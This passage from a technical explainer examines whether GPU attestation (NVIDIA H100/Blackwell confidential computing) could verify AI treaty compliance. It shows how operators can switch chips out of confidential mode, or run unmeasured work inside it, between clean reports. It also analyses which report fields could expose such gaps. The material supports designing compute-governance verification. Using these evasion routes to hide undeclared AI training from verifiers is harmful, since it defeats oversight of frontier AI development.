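# Attested AI chips switched out of confidential mode to run unmeasured work

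## What attestation proves and what a verifier needs to know

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that protect data while a processor is working on it. Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but a program has to decrypt data before computing on it, and then anyone who administers the machine can usually read it from memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines the technique as protecting data in use "by performing computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". CPU makers offered it first, and NVIDIA extended it in 2023 to the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind used to train and run large AI models. On the later Blackwell chips, the encryption also covers the links between GPUs in one system, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

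Cloud customers use these features to keep secrets from the cloud company. Researchers in AI governance have proposed a second use: a government or treaty body could use them to obtain proof of what the chips had been doing. The EU's AI Act, for instance, sets extra requirements for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on figures that developers reported about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. However, the owner of a GPU can switch confidential mode off, and the GPU produces its signed proof, the attestation report, only on request. How much a treaty body could learn this way depends on what one report proves.

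### A hospital rents a GPU

Suppose a hospital rents a cloud GPU to run a diagnostic model on patient scans and doesn't want the cloud company's staff to see the scans. The hospital's software runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that hardware isolates from everything else on it, including the host operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). In today's clouds, this environment is often an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU hides from the host. The GPU joins it by isolating its own memory and encrypting the data it exchanges with the CPU. The hospital can't see these protections remotely, and the company could provide an ordinary machine labeled as confidential. Attestation is the procedure that gives the hospital evidence that the protections are in place.

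The evidence consists of measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of firmware, software or configuration. A hash is a short string that changes if the input is altered. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, Internet Engineering Task Force, 2023) describes how a device can take measurements in a chain while it boots. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader then measures the operating-system kernel, and so on. Nothing measures the first link, so the manufacturer has to vouch for it. This part of the chip, which also holds the chip's identity key, is called the root of trust because every later check relies on it.

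The hospital now sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and asks for a report. The chip signs the nonce and the measurements together. The hospital follows the signature through a chain of certificates back to the manufacturer to confirm that a genuine chip signed the report. It also checks that the report contains its nonce, which rules out an old report passed off as new. Then it compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes it expects to see. The manufacturer publishes the reference values for approved firmware, and the hospital has computed the ones for the software it supplied. The hospital sends the key that decrypts the scans only if the measurements match.

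The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) requires this order. Whoever holds the secrets must check both the hardware and the code before releasing them, because a genuine chip running tampered code could still leak everything. A report on the hardware alone shows only that a protected environment exists somewhere, not that the code of interest is running in it. The hospital can easily check this because it chose the code and knows its hash.

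Attestation gives the hospital a snapshot of the chip's state. A matching nonce proves that the chip signed after the hospital sent its request. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the chip may have collected the values well before it signed them, and that its state may change immediately afterwards. The hospital can tolerate this because a GPU wipes its memory as it changes mode, so the scans are not exposed, and because the GPU's earlier work for other customers doesn't matter to the hospital.

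The hospital can enforce the check because the cloud company needs its scans to do the job, and the hospital sends them only after it receives a correct report. If no report comes, the hospital loses an afternoon and takes its scans to another provider.

### When the operator supplies the work

Under a treaty or a regulation the parties stand differently. The operator owns and runs the chips and makes claims about their use; the verifier checks those claims and does not trust the operator. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call the operator the "Prover". So do Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, who add that some agreements would require a state to play both parts, demonstrating its own compliance while it checks its peers. (The internet architecture uses "verifier" more narrowly, for whoever appraises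 the evidence, and "relying party" for whoever acts on the result. The hospital was both.)

Suppose a rule of the kind Baker and colleagues have in mind bans deploying a frontier model at scale until tests have measured how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. The operator has the chips, the software and the data, and it decides whether anyone requests an attestation report. The verifier has nothing to withhold if no report arrives, because the operator needs no data from it, and a job computes just as well without a report.

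The usual threat model also fits treaty verification poorly. In *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of large generative models, the adversary controls the hypervisor and everything else outside the protected virtual machine. The field's standard assumption is a hostile host and a tenant with honest reasons for wanting the protection. A treaty operator is both host and tenant, and it also writes the software inside the virtual machine, so the protection mostly keeps the verifier out. States may welcome this, and Harack and colleagues count on it, because a state is unlikely to agree to prove its compliance if the proof exposes its models or military secrets. But it leaves the verifier with only what the signed records contain.

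Confidential computing does not guarantee that an attestation report will arrive. Both *PAL*M* and ANSSI exclude denial of service, meaning attacks that only stop the protected machine from running. That exclusion is sensible for a hospital, which notices the outage and sends no data, but for a treaty verifier the missing report may itself be the violation.

The hospital asked only whether one machine was fit to receive its data at that moment, but the treaty verifier needs a complete account of what every chip in a cluster has done since the last inspection.

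### Declared and undeclared use

Baker and colleagues base their framework on declarations. Operators report, through channels that preserve confidentiality, which large clusters they own and what they have used them for, down to model weights, training data and code. The verifier then has two tasks.

The verifier has to check that declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. An operator might lie about what it ran, or describe a forbidden job truthfully and hope that nobody notices, so the verifier must establish both that the declaration is accurate and that the declared work is allowed. An operator could also run undeclared work on clusters the verifier knows about, or keep a cluster secret. If the verifier can rule out all four kinds of cheating, the operator must be complying. Baker and colleagues' framework covers only large-scale use, which they define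 as the work of thousands of high-end chips over several months, and they concede that smaller violations spread across the categories could add up to a large one.

The division matters because a cheating operator will pick whichever route is least likely to get it caught. The regime's overall chance of detecting a violation is therefore roughly its chance of detecting one by that route. Excellent evidence about declared work is of very little use if undeclared work on the same chips goes unseen.

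Attestation is, or could become, a good way to check an operator's claims about the work it declares. If an operator says it served a certain model with certain safeguards, a signed report that ties the software's hash to a genuine chip is evidence that it did. A trusted execution environment also lets a verifier test the operator's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined. Baker and colleagues propose that chips also sign certificates stating which code and data produced a given model, and a limited version of such a certificate exists as open-source software. Ansari, however, thinks attesting AI workloads for governance still needs research. He sees a substantial though narrowing gap between commercial attestation, built for cloud customers, and attestation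 that could withstand a state with physical access to the chips.

Even perfect reports don't directly support the second half, the claim that nothing else took place, because that claim concerns the chip time the reports don't cover. An operator with 10,000 GPUs can deliver 7.2 million GPU-hours over a 30-day month. If it declares a job of 5 million GPU-hours and backs it with flawless reports from every chip, 2.2 million GPU-hours are left over. The reports would look exactly the same whether the chips sat idle for that time or trained a second model. The verifier therefore has to know the total capacity and account for the remaining hours, an approach known as compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion from the design of a dedicated verification processor beside the AI chip: to prove that some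 computation did not happen, an operator needs receipts for all the work that did, and the receipts must add up to the hardware's capacity.

Baker and colleagues state that verification on the chip requires certain firmware to be present continuously, not only at occasional checks. A verifier may be right to demand reports around the clock and treat any missing one as a breach, but ordinary attestation does not supply what this would require. Baker and colleagues also count it as tampering if an operator turns off secure boot (the feature that restricts a chip to approved system software) where the manufacturer made it optional, although a cloud customer would call that a configuration choice.

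Harack and colleagues are fairly hopeful about the confidential computing features that leading chips already have, and think a rapid rollout is possible. But their scheme also requires a neutral data centre that both sides have verified, and hardware that both sides have inspected and continuously monitor. Much of the assurance about undeclared work would have to come from these additions.

Attestation can't reveal secret clusters, because nobody can request a report from a chip they don't suspect exists. Verifiers have to rely on chip registries, inspections and intelligence services to find those. For the chips a verifier does know about, attestation leaves two gaps.

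### Two gaps on known chips

The first is time outside confidential mode. The operator can set the GPU to confidential, ordinary or developer mode. A chip can give a valid report on Monday, spend the week in ordinary mode on undeclared work, and give another valid report the following Monday. Both reports are true, but the days between them are unattested time, for which the verifier has no signed evidence of the chip's mode or software.

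The second gap occurs inside confidential mode and is easier to overlook. The hospital's machine produced two reports, one from the CPU and one from the GPU. As *PAL*M* describes it, the H100 measures and attests to its own configuration, such as its boot code, its firmware and the fact that it is in confidential mode. The CPU contributes a measurement of the virtual machine at launch. Neither report necessarily identifies the model or the data that the operator loads later. ANSSI notes that a confidential virtual machine can acquire memory pages after start-up whose contents no attestation report reflects. It also notes that the chain of checks usually stops once the operating system has started, while the workload usually runs on top of that system.

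The hospital could accept this because it had supplied the software and knew what the software would load next. A verifier checking a virtual machine that the operator built may learn only that a familiar operating system started on a genuine chip in the right mode. The machine could then have run the declared model or a different one. This is unmeasured work, meaning work that no attestation report or signed record identifies, whatever mode the chip is in. A rule that chips must never leave confidential mode would prevent operators from running unmeasured work outside that mode, but they could still run it inside.

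Researchers have begun to look for hidden work without relying on the chip's own reports. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), for example, tests whether the electrical current that a GPU draws fits the work its operator has declared. Methods that do rely on the chip's reports must assume that its keys and silicon are intact. A physical attack that extracted the keys would defeat every fix built into the chip, because the operator could then forge whatever record the fix was meant to protect. This assumption is generous, because ANSSI points out that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from what they undertake to resist, and that extracting the keys would void every guarantee that attestation provides.

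## How a GPU is switched into and out of confidential mode

A server's administrator can switch a GPU out of confidential mode by changing a setting, using commands that NVIDIA publishes. An operator who wants a week in ordinary mode therefore doesn't need to attack the chip. In a cloud, the hypervisor sets the mode, according to *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a joint NVIDIA and Microsoft talk on the H100 generation of GPUs. The hospital can accept this because it sends no scans if the attestation report shows the wrong mode, but a treaty operator loses no customer by choosing ordinary mode.

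### From the stored setting to a running program

The GPU stores its mode as a few bits in an attached EEPROM, a small memory chip that keeps its contents without power. Software on the host can write those bits by sending a command over PCIe, the connection between the CPU and the GPU. This needs only administrator rights and a short script. Lenovo Press, a server maker's technical publisher, prints commands that change the mode of each GPU in the machine. The baseboard management controller, a small second computer on the server's motherboard with its own network interface, can also write the bits. Technicians use it to manage the machine remotely, so a person can change the mode without logging in to the host operating system.

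A running GPU can't change mode, so newly written bits take effect only after the host resets the GPU and it boots into the mode stored in the EEPROM. Until then, the stored mode can differ from the running mode. An inspector who read only the EEPROM would learn which mode the GPU will start in next, but not necessarily which mode it is in now.

During the reset, firmware on the GPU wipes the memory, the internal state and all session keys, whatever the old and new modes are. It blocks access to the GPU over PCIe until the wipe is complete. The wipe protects the customer's data, but it also removes any trace in GPU memory of the work that ran before the switch, which a verifier might have wanted to see.

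If the bits select confidential mode, the firmware sets up hardware firewalls before it opens the PCIe connection. Most of the GPU's memory becomes a protected region that neither the CPU nor other GPUs can read directly. The copy engines can move data out only in encrypted form, and the processors that do the computing can't write outside the region.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tested one of these firewalls on an H100. Their program acted as a hostile host and read every four-byte slot in the 16-megabyte window through which the host sees the GPU's control registers, about 4.2 million reads in each mode. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero and 80.25% returned an error code. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, so an attacker cannot tell a hidden register from an empty slot. However, 1,042 slots still returned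 values, and Gu and colleagues asked NVIDIA to explain what those registers do and why the host needs them. The firewall would also block monitoring software that a verifier had placed on the host, since it treats all software there as hostile.

The NVIDIA driver inside the confidential virtual machine then opens a secure session with the GPU. The driver and GPU use SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices, to agree on a master secret, from which they derive separate keys for each kind of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100. A confidential GPU needs a protected virtual machine on the CPU to hold the other copy of the keys.

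Attestation software in the virtual machine can now collect the GPU's certificates and attestation report. The report holds 64 measurement records and identifies the GPU's mode. The software compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values, either inside the virtual machine or through a service that NVIDIA runs. It can request another report at any time, but the sequence does not require it to.

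In confidential mode, the driver still accepts no work until someone sets a ready flag. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper, that programs may run only after attestation has succeeded. But according to release notes that NVIDIA (2025) published the same month, the attestation software or the users themselves can set the flag by hand. NVIDIA's own verification tool needs root privileges, meaning full control of the system it runs on, to set the flag. A hospital has that control in its own virtual machine, as does a treaty operator, so a set flag doesn't prove that anyone outside the building has seen a report. A GPU could train an entire model in confidential mode without the verifier receiving any report.

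An operator leaves confidential mode by the same steps used to enter it: writing the mode bits, resetting the GPU and wiping it. Operators who stay in confidential mode also have to reset the GPU often, because the driver can load only once per boot. When the virtual machine shuts down and its driver exits, the GPU locks until the next reset. A verifier who knows only that the GPU was reset therefore can't tell whether the operator changed its mode or made a routine switch between customers.

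The operator can't skip or alter the wipe or the firewalls, because NVIDIA-signed firmware controls both. The operator's staff control everything else, from the stored bits to the ready flag, and they can switch modes without anyone's permission unless NVIDIA locks the switch.

### A cluster can switch in minutes

Large operators can change the mode across a whole cluster at once. NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* describes the procedure for clusters that run on Kubernetes, a widely used system for scheduling work across many machines. The cluster administrator sets a default mode for the whole cluster or uses a label to set the mode of a single server, and a management program then changes the mode and resets the GPUs. The administrator has to stop users' jobs first because the program doesn't stop them.

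Switching a GPU out of confidential mode and back takes too little time to deter anyone. After an administrator turns the mode off, the new state takes one to two minutes to appear. If the return takes about as long, a GPU that spends a week in ordinary mode loses roughly four of the week's 10,080 minutes to switching, plus the time the operator needs to stop and restart jobs. All the servers can switch at the same time, so a cluster of 10,000 GPUs needn't take much longer than a single machine.

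Confidential mode is off by default on the GPU itself, but NVIDIA's Kubernetes software selects it unless the administrator specifies otherwise. A cluster whose owner never installed that software or thought about confidential computing is therefore in ordinary mode without anyone having chosen it.

The Kubernetes software also labels each server with its current mode and whether it is ready for confidential work. A verifier can't rely on these labels, because they are entries in the operator's own database and the GPU doesn't sign them.

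Confidential mode is also set for each GPU separately, not for the whole server. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud give the example of a server with four GPUs, three of which serve confidential virtual machines while the fourth runs in ordinary mode for a conventional one. A valid report from one of the three is no evidence about the fourth. A verifier therefore needs a report from every GPU, identified by serial number or some other fixed identity. Otherwise, an operator could answer each request from whichever chip was in confidential mode.

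### The modes compared

NVIDIA offered ordinary, confidential and DevTools modes when it released the feature for the H100. It later added Protected PCIe for servers with eight GPUs from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. In this mode, all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them join a single confidential virtual machine. Protected PCIe leaves the traffic between the GPUs unencrypted to make it faster, and extends attestation to the switches that carry it.

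| Mode | Protections | Performance counters | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (CC-Off) | None | On | Can't pass as confidential |
| Confidential (CC-On) | Firewalls up; traffic between CPU and GPU encrypted | Off | Can pass |
| DevTools | Confidential software path with the protections off | On | Fails, and the report identifies the mode |
| Protected PCIe (Hopper only) | Firewalls up; traffic between CPU and GPU encrypted, traffic between GPUs unencrypted | NVIDIA's profiling tools don't work | Can pass; covers GPUs and switches |

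NVIDIA's documents describe DevTools mode differently. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud state that the protections are off while the driver follows the same paths as in confidential mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that all the encryption paths stay enabled and that only access to the performance counters changes. Both descriptions could be right if the driver still encrypts its transfers while the firewalls are open, though neither document states this explicitly. The difference hardly matters to a verifier because, according to NVIDIA's release notes, a GPU in DevTools mode clearly identifies itself and fails attestation. It also starts with its ready flag already set, so it will accept work without any check.

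It is less clear whether a GPU in ordinary mode can produce a report. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list ordinary mode among the three modes that a report can show, but they also describe the GPU as generating its report while it boots in confidential mode. A verifier therefore shouldn't assume that a GPU in ordinary mode will sign a report showing that mode. In practice, the sign of ordinary mode may be that no acceptable report arrives.

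### Later chips and other makers

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, can encrypt the links between GPUs. The switches on those links therefore no longer have to be trusted, so Protected PCIe is not needed, and operators of Blackwell servers use the plain confidential setting however many GPUs they combine. Software support for combining GPUs came later than the hardware. The release notes of August 2025 still allowed only one B200, a Blackwell data-center GPU, per confidential virtual machine. By 2026 the limit had risen to eight on the B200 and its successor, the B300, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

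Blackwell also supports two standards, TDISP and IDE, that let a virtual machine treat the GPU as part of its own protected space. On Hopper, data bound for the GPU has to pass through a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that outsiders can read but that holds only encrypted data. TDISP and IDE remove the need for this buffer if the CPU, the firmware and any PCIe switch in between support them.

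NVIDIA's next platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends confidential mode's protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA announced it at the CES trade show in January 2026, and VentureBeat reported that it encrypts every connection in the rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The larger domain makes confidential mode practical for larger jobs, so owners have one less legitimate reason to switch it off, but it doesn't by itself prevent them from doing so.

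Some chips in China have the same switch. The firmware that NVIDIA lists for confidential mode includes versions for the H800 and the H20, which the company designed for the Chinese market under American export limits. NVIDIA's documents don't show whether AMD's Instinct GPUs, Google's TPUs or Chinese designs such as Huawei's Ascend have a comparable switch, so each maker's chips would have to be checked separately. Gu and colleagues note that researchers have built confidential computing for other kinds of AI accelerator, but a research design doesn't establish what a commercial chip in a data center can do. The parties to a treaty that covered mixed clusters would need to know, for every model of chip, whether it can sign a report (if it can't, all of its time is unattested), whether it has modes, who sets them, and whether the report identifies the mode.

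### The CPU has a debug setting of its own

CPU makers let developers open a confidential virtual machine for debugging. On Intel's TDX, whoever creates the virtual machine can set a debug attribute that lets the host read and change the machine's memory and registers. On AMD's SEV-SNP, each virtual machine starts with a policy that includes a debug bit. If the bit is set, the hypervisor can have the CPU's security processor decrypt the machine's memory.

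Both settings are fixed at launch and appear in the CPU's signed report, so a verifier can see them. It should reject any report that has debugging on, because even if the launch measurement is correct, the host could have changed the software in memory afterward. AMD's bit shows only that the policy allowed debugging, not that anyone used it, but a careful verifier has to treat both cases the same way.

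Unlike the GPU, the CPU doesn't need a reset to do unprotected work. It can run confidential and conventional virtual machines side by side, and its report describes only one virtual machine. An operator could keep a small confidential virtual machine running all month to answer the verifier's requests while a conventional one on the same server used a GPU in ordinary mode. The operator wouldn't need a debug setting, and every report from the confidential virtual machine would be true.

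### Why honest operators leave the mode

Engineers leave confidential mode to find out why their programs are slow. GPUs have counters that measure how the hardware spends its time, but an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing, so confidential mode turns them off. NVIDIA warns developers that the firewalls also block Nsight Systems, its main profiling tool, and it provides DevTools mode for profiling.

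*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, which comes from a confidential-computing company, includes measurements that couldn't be taken in confidential mode. To time individual tasks that the CPU sends to the GPU, the benchmarking team turned on a GPU debug mode for those runs and kept them out of the throughput results. Programs that tune themselves have a similar problem. They try several versions of a calculation and keep the fastest, but confidential mode restricts the timer they normally use, which can return negative durations. They may then choose a slow version unless their developers switch them to another clock.

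Other functions don't work at all in confidential mode. NVIDIA's August 2025 list of these includes sharing data with graphics programs, several ways of copying data, and a service that lets multiple processes share one GPU. NVIDIA said it might enable that service later, but it called others on the list incompatible with confidential computing.

The most important of those for large AI models is GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Jobs that run across many servers use it to exchange data quickly. In confidential mode, the data has to travel through encrypted buffers from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and from there to the second GPU. In the Blackwell benchmarks, the encrypted path between one GPU and its CPU carried about 10 gigabytes per second, and adding CPU threads didn't make it faster. The benchmarks covered only a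 single server, so they don't show how much performance a job across hundreds of servers would lose. But Baker and colleagues' framework is about such jobs, with thousands of chips working for months. The operators most important to monitor under a treaty may thus have the best technical reason for using ordinary mode. TDISP could remove the obstacle if both the network card and the GPU supported it, but the benchmarked system did not yet offer this.

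Limits on combining GPUs also give operators a reason to leave confidential mode. Protected PCIe works only on air-cooled servers with eight Hopper GPUs, and all eight must be assigned to one virtual machine. It also can't replace its encryption keys while a job is running. Each encrypted transfer uses up a number that must never repeat under the same key, and when the numbers run out, the application crashes. NVIDIA advises restarting the virtual machine in this mode, which would interrupt a long training run.

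### What the mode costs in speed

A GPU computes at full speed inside the protected region, but delays arise when work or data crosses the region's border. On a B200 GPU, each task that the CPU submitted took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, against 3.45 in ordinary mode, and encryption reduced the bandwidth of the links between GPUs by roughly 10 to 18%. A program that submits thousands of small tasks therefore slows down much more than one that submits a few large ones. In a synthetic test with about 181 submissions per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long. When the testers recorded the whole step and submitted it as one unit, it took only 1.04 times as long.

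*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, from June 2026, has the newest measurements and compares the two modes on a single server with the same disks and models. MiniMax-M2.7 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its 229 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word).

| Workload on B200 GPUs | GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
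| Training a dense model with 41 billion parameters, 16-bit arithmetic | 8 | 13% more time |
| Training the 41-billion-parameter model, 8-bit arithmetic | 8 | 24% more time |
| Training a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters | 8 | 11% more time |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 8 | About 3% less throughput |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 4 | About 1.5% less throughput |
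| Serving MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out | 8 | 14% less throughput |
| Serving Qwen2.5-72B with modified software, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out | 1 | 0.6% less throughput at most |
| Serving Qwen3-8B with unmodified software | 1 | 34–39% less throughput |

The large penalty in the last row comes from the serving software. Normally the GPU starts on the next token while the CPU collects the previous one. Confidential mode makes the software wait for each copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. A patch that moves the copying to a separate thread removes nearly all the loss. The training penalty is harder to avoid because it comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, and no patch in the study removed it.

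NVIDIA's own tests, also from 2026, used an eight-GPU B300 server and Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters. With patched software, confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. NVIDIA advertises this as up to 98% of normal performance, which reflects the better results but not the worst. NVIDIA sells the feature, and the benchmarking team's employer is in the same business, so both had a reason to look for configurations that worked well, though they also published the ones that didn't.

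The gap was much wider on older hardware with a less favorable workload. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which one H100 served three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. The GPU ran one model at a time, so it had to load a new one whenever a request needed a different model, and each load crossed the encrypted connection. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher with confidential mode off, so turning it on reduced throughput by about 31 to 41%. With a 40-second deadline for each request, the system met about 70% of deadlines in ordinary mode and 50% in confidential mode.

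A verifier can use these figures to judge an operator's excuses. An operator that serves one large model on Blackwell GPUs and claims that confidential mode is far too slow probably hasn't updated its software. An operator that trains models has a better case. If the 13% penalty held at scale, a training job that needs 5 million GPU-hours in ordinary mode would need 650,000 more in confidential mode, equivalent to about 900 GPUs running for a month. This estimate excludes any slowdown from losing GPUDirect RDMA between servers.

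Being out of confidential mode is therefore not evidence of wrongdoing. A regime that treated it as evidence would accuse engineers who were profiling their code, companies training declared models across several servers, and owners who had never changed the factory setting. It would also be hard to enforce, because a violator could give any of the same explanations, and the switch wipes the GPU's memory, so nothing there would contradict them.

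## What an attestation report says about earlier time

Switching a GPU's mode wipes its memory, so a verifier who wants to know what the chip ran last week needs a record kept somewhere else. On the H100, nearly everything in the next attestation report describes the current boot, and no field that NVIDIA has documented would show that the chip had been in ordinary mode for a week. An internet standard defines fields that would reveal part of this history, but NVIDIA's published lists for its GPUs omit most of them.

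### Why a report describes the present

The nonce, which NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* sets at 32 bytes, shows when the report was signed but not what the chip did earlier. The measurements cover little of that earlier time either. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud group the H100's measurements by what they record. Some come from fuses that NVIDIA sets during manufacturing, which determine things such as the chip's confidential computing features. Others cover the firmware stored on the board, the microcode that the driver loads, and the settings that the GPU applies as it boots, including its firewalls and the state of its debugging interfaces. The rest reflect settings that software can change while the GPU runs.

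A report can show how NVIDIA built the chip and how the chip is set up now, but its measurements don't cover the time in between. Stored firmware carries over from one boot to the next, but the report shows only the current version. If the operator installed another NVIDIA-signed version for a week and then restored the first, the measurement would be the same.

### A week in ordinary mode between two reports

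Suppose an H100 gives a verifier a valid report at 9:00 on Monday. At 9:10 the operator resets the GPU into ordinary mode and starts training an undeclared model. At 8:50 the following Monday the operator resets the GPU back into confidential mode and starts the same virtual machine with the same driver. At 9:00 the GPU gives a second valid report, and the verifier compares the two.

Two reports from the same GPU have different nonces and signatures, but the GPU probably signed both with the same key. Gu and colleagues describe how the GPU derives this key by mixing a secret in its fuses with measurements of its firmware. The key should therefore stay the same through any number of resets, or a week in ordinary mode, unless a firmware update changes it.

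The report also contains a readable block that identifies the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware on the GPU's board. Both are the same as a week earlier because the operator restored the same setup. The protected memory size and GPU model, which Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud also list as readable, would match for the same reason.

That leaves the 64 measurement records. NVIDIA publishes reference values for each version of the driver and the VBIOS, and every healthy GPU running those versions has to match them. A record that depended on one chip's history would fail this comparison on some healthy chips, so the records that NVIDIA compares can't contain that history. Any records outside the comparison might conceivably differ after a week in ordinary mode, but this is hard to judge because NVIDIA's reference files list entries by number, without descriptions of what each one measures. An owner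 of an H100 could find out by running the example and comparing all 64 records. Even if one did differ, a verifier would need NVIDIA to explain why before treating the difference as evidence.

The "Event Log" mentioned in NVIDIA's own material might be an exception. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list it among the readable information that the GPU signs, next to the driver version and the device configuration, but they don't describe its contents. In other computing systems, the event log of a measured boot usually lists the components that a machine has loaded since it last started, so that a verifier can work out how the final hashes were produced. Such a log would start afresh after each reset. It could cover earlier events only if it were kept in storage that the reset doesn't wipe.

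NVIDIA's verification code doesn't clear this up, because the "event_log" there is a file in which the verification program records its own progress, not the GPU's history. Until NVIDIA documents the GPU's log, a verifier can't count on it for evidence about earlier boots.

The second report would be equally clean if the operator had used DevTools mode that week. A GPU fails attestation while it is in DevTools mode, but the failure doesn't carry over to the next boot.

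### Debug status

Other devices can report more about their past. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines a standard format for attestation messages. Each piece of information about a device is a "claim", and four of the standard claims concern earlier time: debug status, uptime, boot count and boot seed.

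The debug status covers diagnostic hardware in the chip, such as JTAG, a test port through which engineers can control a processor. It also covers privileged debugging software that can inspect or change memory across the system. The claim can take five values, and each one leaves some period during which debugging could have been enabled.

| Debug status | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
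|---|---|---|
| Enabled | Nothing | Debugging now or at any earlier time |
| Disabled | Debugging at the moment of the report | Debugging a minute earlier or a minute later |
| Disabled since boot | Debugging at any time in the current boot | Debugging in the boot before, and later in this one |
| Disabled permanently | Debugging in the current boot, and later debugging by anyone except the manufacturer | Later debugging by the manufacturer; debugging in boots before the permanent lock |
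| Disabled fully and permanently | Debugging in the current boot and any later debugging | Debugging in boots before the permanent lock |

The debug status "disabled since boot" covers only the time since the last boot, so an operator can make it true by resetting the device. If somebody debugs a chip all week, turns debugging off and reboots, the chip can correctly report "disabled since boot" a minute later. The two permanent values can cover earlier time, provided the verifier also knows when the lock took effect, which the claim doesn't include. If the manufacturer disabled debugging by blowing a fuse at the factory, for example, they cover the chip's whole working life.

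None of the five debug-status values would reveal the H100's week in ordinary mode, because ordinary mode is not a debugging facility. A GPU can train a model at full speed with every debug port closed, so even "disabled fully and permanently" would be true of the chip on both Mondays and every day between them.

Lundblade and colleagues also warn against applying one part's debug status to another. A token can describe a whole server, with a separate entry for each component. If the server's entry shows debugging as off, the recipient must not assume that it is off in a component too. A verifier would therefore need the debug status claim from every GPU.

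### Uptime, boot count and boot seed

The other three claims concern restarts, and they are more useful to a treaty verifier because a GPU must restart to change mode. Uptime is the number of seconds since the device last booted, and the boot count is the number of times it has booted. The boot seed is a value the device creates at each boot, so anyone can tell whether two reports come from the same boot.

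An attestation report that includes uptime is evidence about the past as well as the present. If a GPU signs at time *t* that it is in confidential mode and has been up for *u* seconds, it must have been in confidential mode from *t* − *u* until *t*. Suppose the verifier's previous report dates from time *s*. If *u* is at least *t* − *s*, the GPU did not reset between the reports and its mode did not change. If *u* is shorter, the GPU could have been in another mode at some point between *s* and *t* − *u*.

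In the example, the uptime on the second Monday would be 600 seconds. A week has 604,800 seconds, so the verifier would have no evidence of the mode for 604,200 of them. It would know that the GPU had been reset, but not how often or into which mode.

Comparing the boot seeds in two reports shows only whether the GPU was reset between them. If the seeds match, the GPU stayed in one boot, and therefore in one mode, the whole time. If they differ, the GPU was reset at least once, but the verifier can't tell from the seeds when or how many times.

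The boot count can rule out a mode switch that uptime alone can't. Suppose the operator resets the GPU once, on Thursday morning, to hand it to a new customer. On the second Monday the uptime is four days, which doesn't establish the GPU's mode between the first Monday and Thursday. But if the count has risen by exactly one, the whole period contains only two boots, and each report establishes the mode of one of them. Switching to ordinary mode and back takes at least two resets, so the GPU can't have done so between the reports.

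| What the GPU did between the two Mondays | Uptime in the second report | Boot seed | Boot count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed in confidential mode with no reset | More than 7 days | Same | Same |
| Changed customers on Thursday at 9:00, always in confidential mode | 4 days | Different | Up by 1 |
| Changed customers on Thursday and again at 8:50 on the second Monday, always in confidential mode | 10 minutes | Different | Up by 2 |
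| Spent the week in ordinary mode | 10 minutes | Different | Up by 2 |

The last two rows are identical. Together, the three claims can rule out cheating if the GPU was reset at most once, but they can't distinguish an honest operator with two resets from a cheating one. This is a serious limit for confidential GPUs, which need a reset whenever the driver must be reloaded. A cloud company that changed customers every day would add seven to the count each week, and the claims would not show whether some of those boots were in ordinary mode.

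These inferences also depend on how the chip stores the numbers it reports. Lundblade and colleagues note that a boot count needs storage that persists on the device. The count would also have to include boots in every mode, and the operator would have to be unable to rewrite it. If the host could edit the count, as it can edit the mode setting, the count would prove nothing about earlier boots.

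### What NVIDIA and the Open Compute Project include

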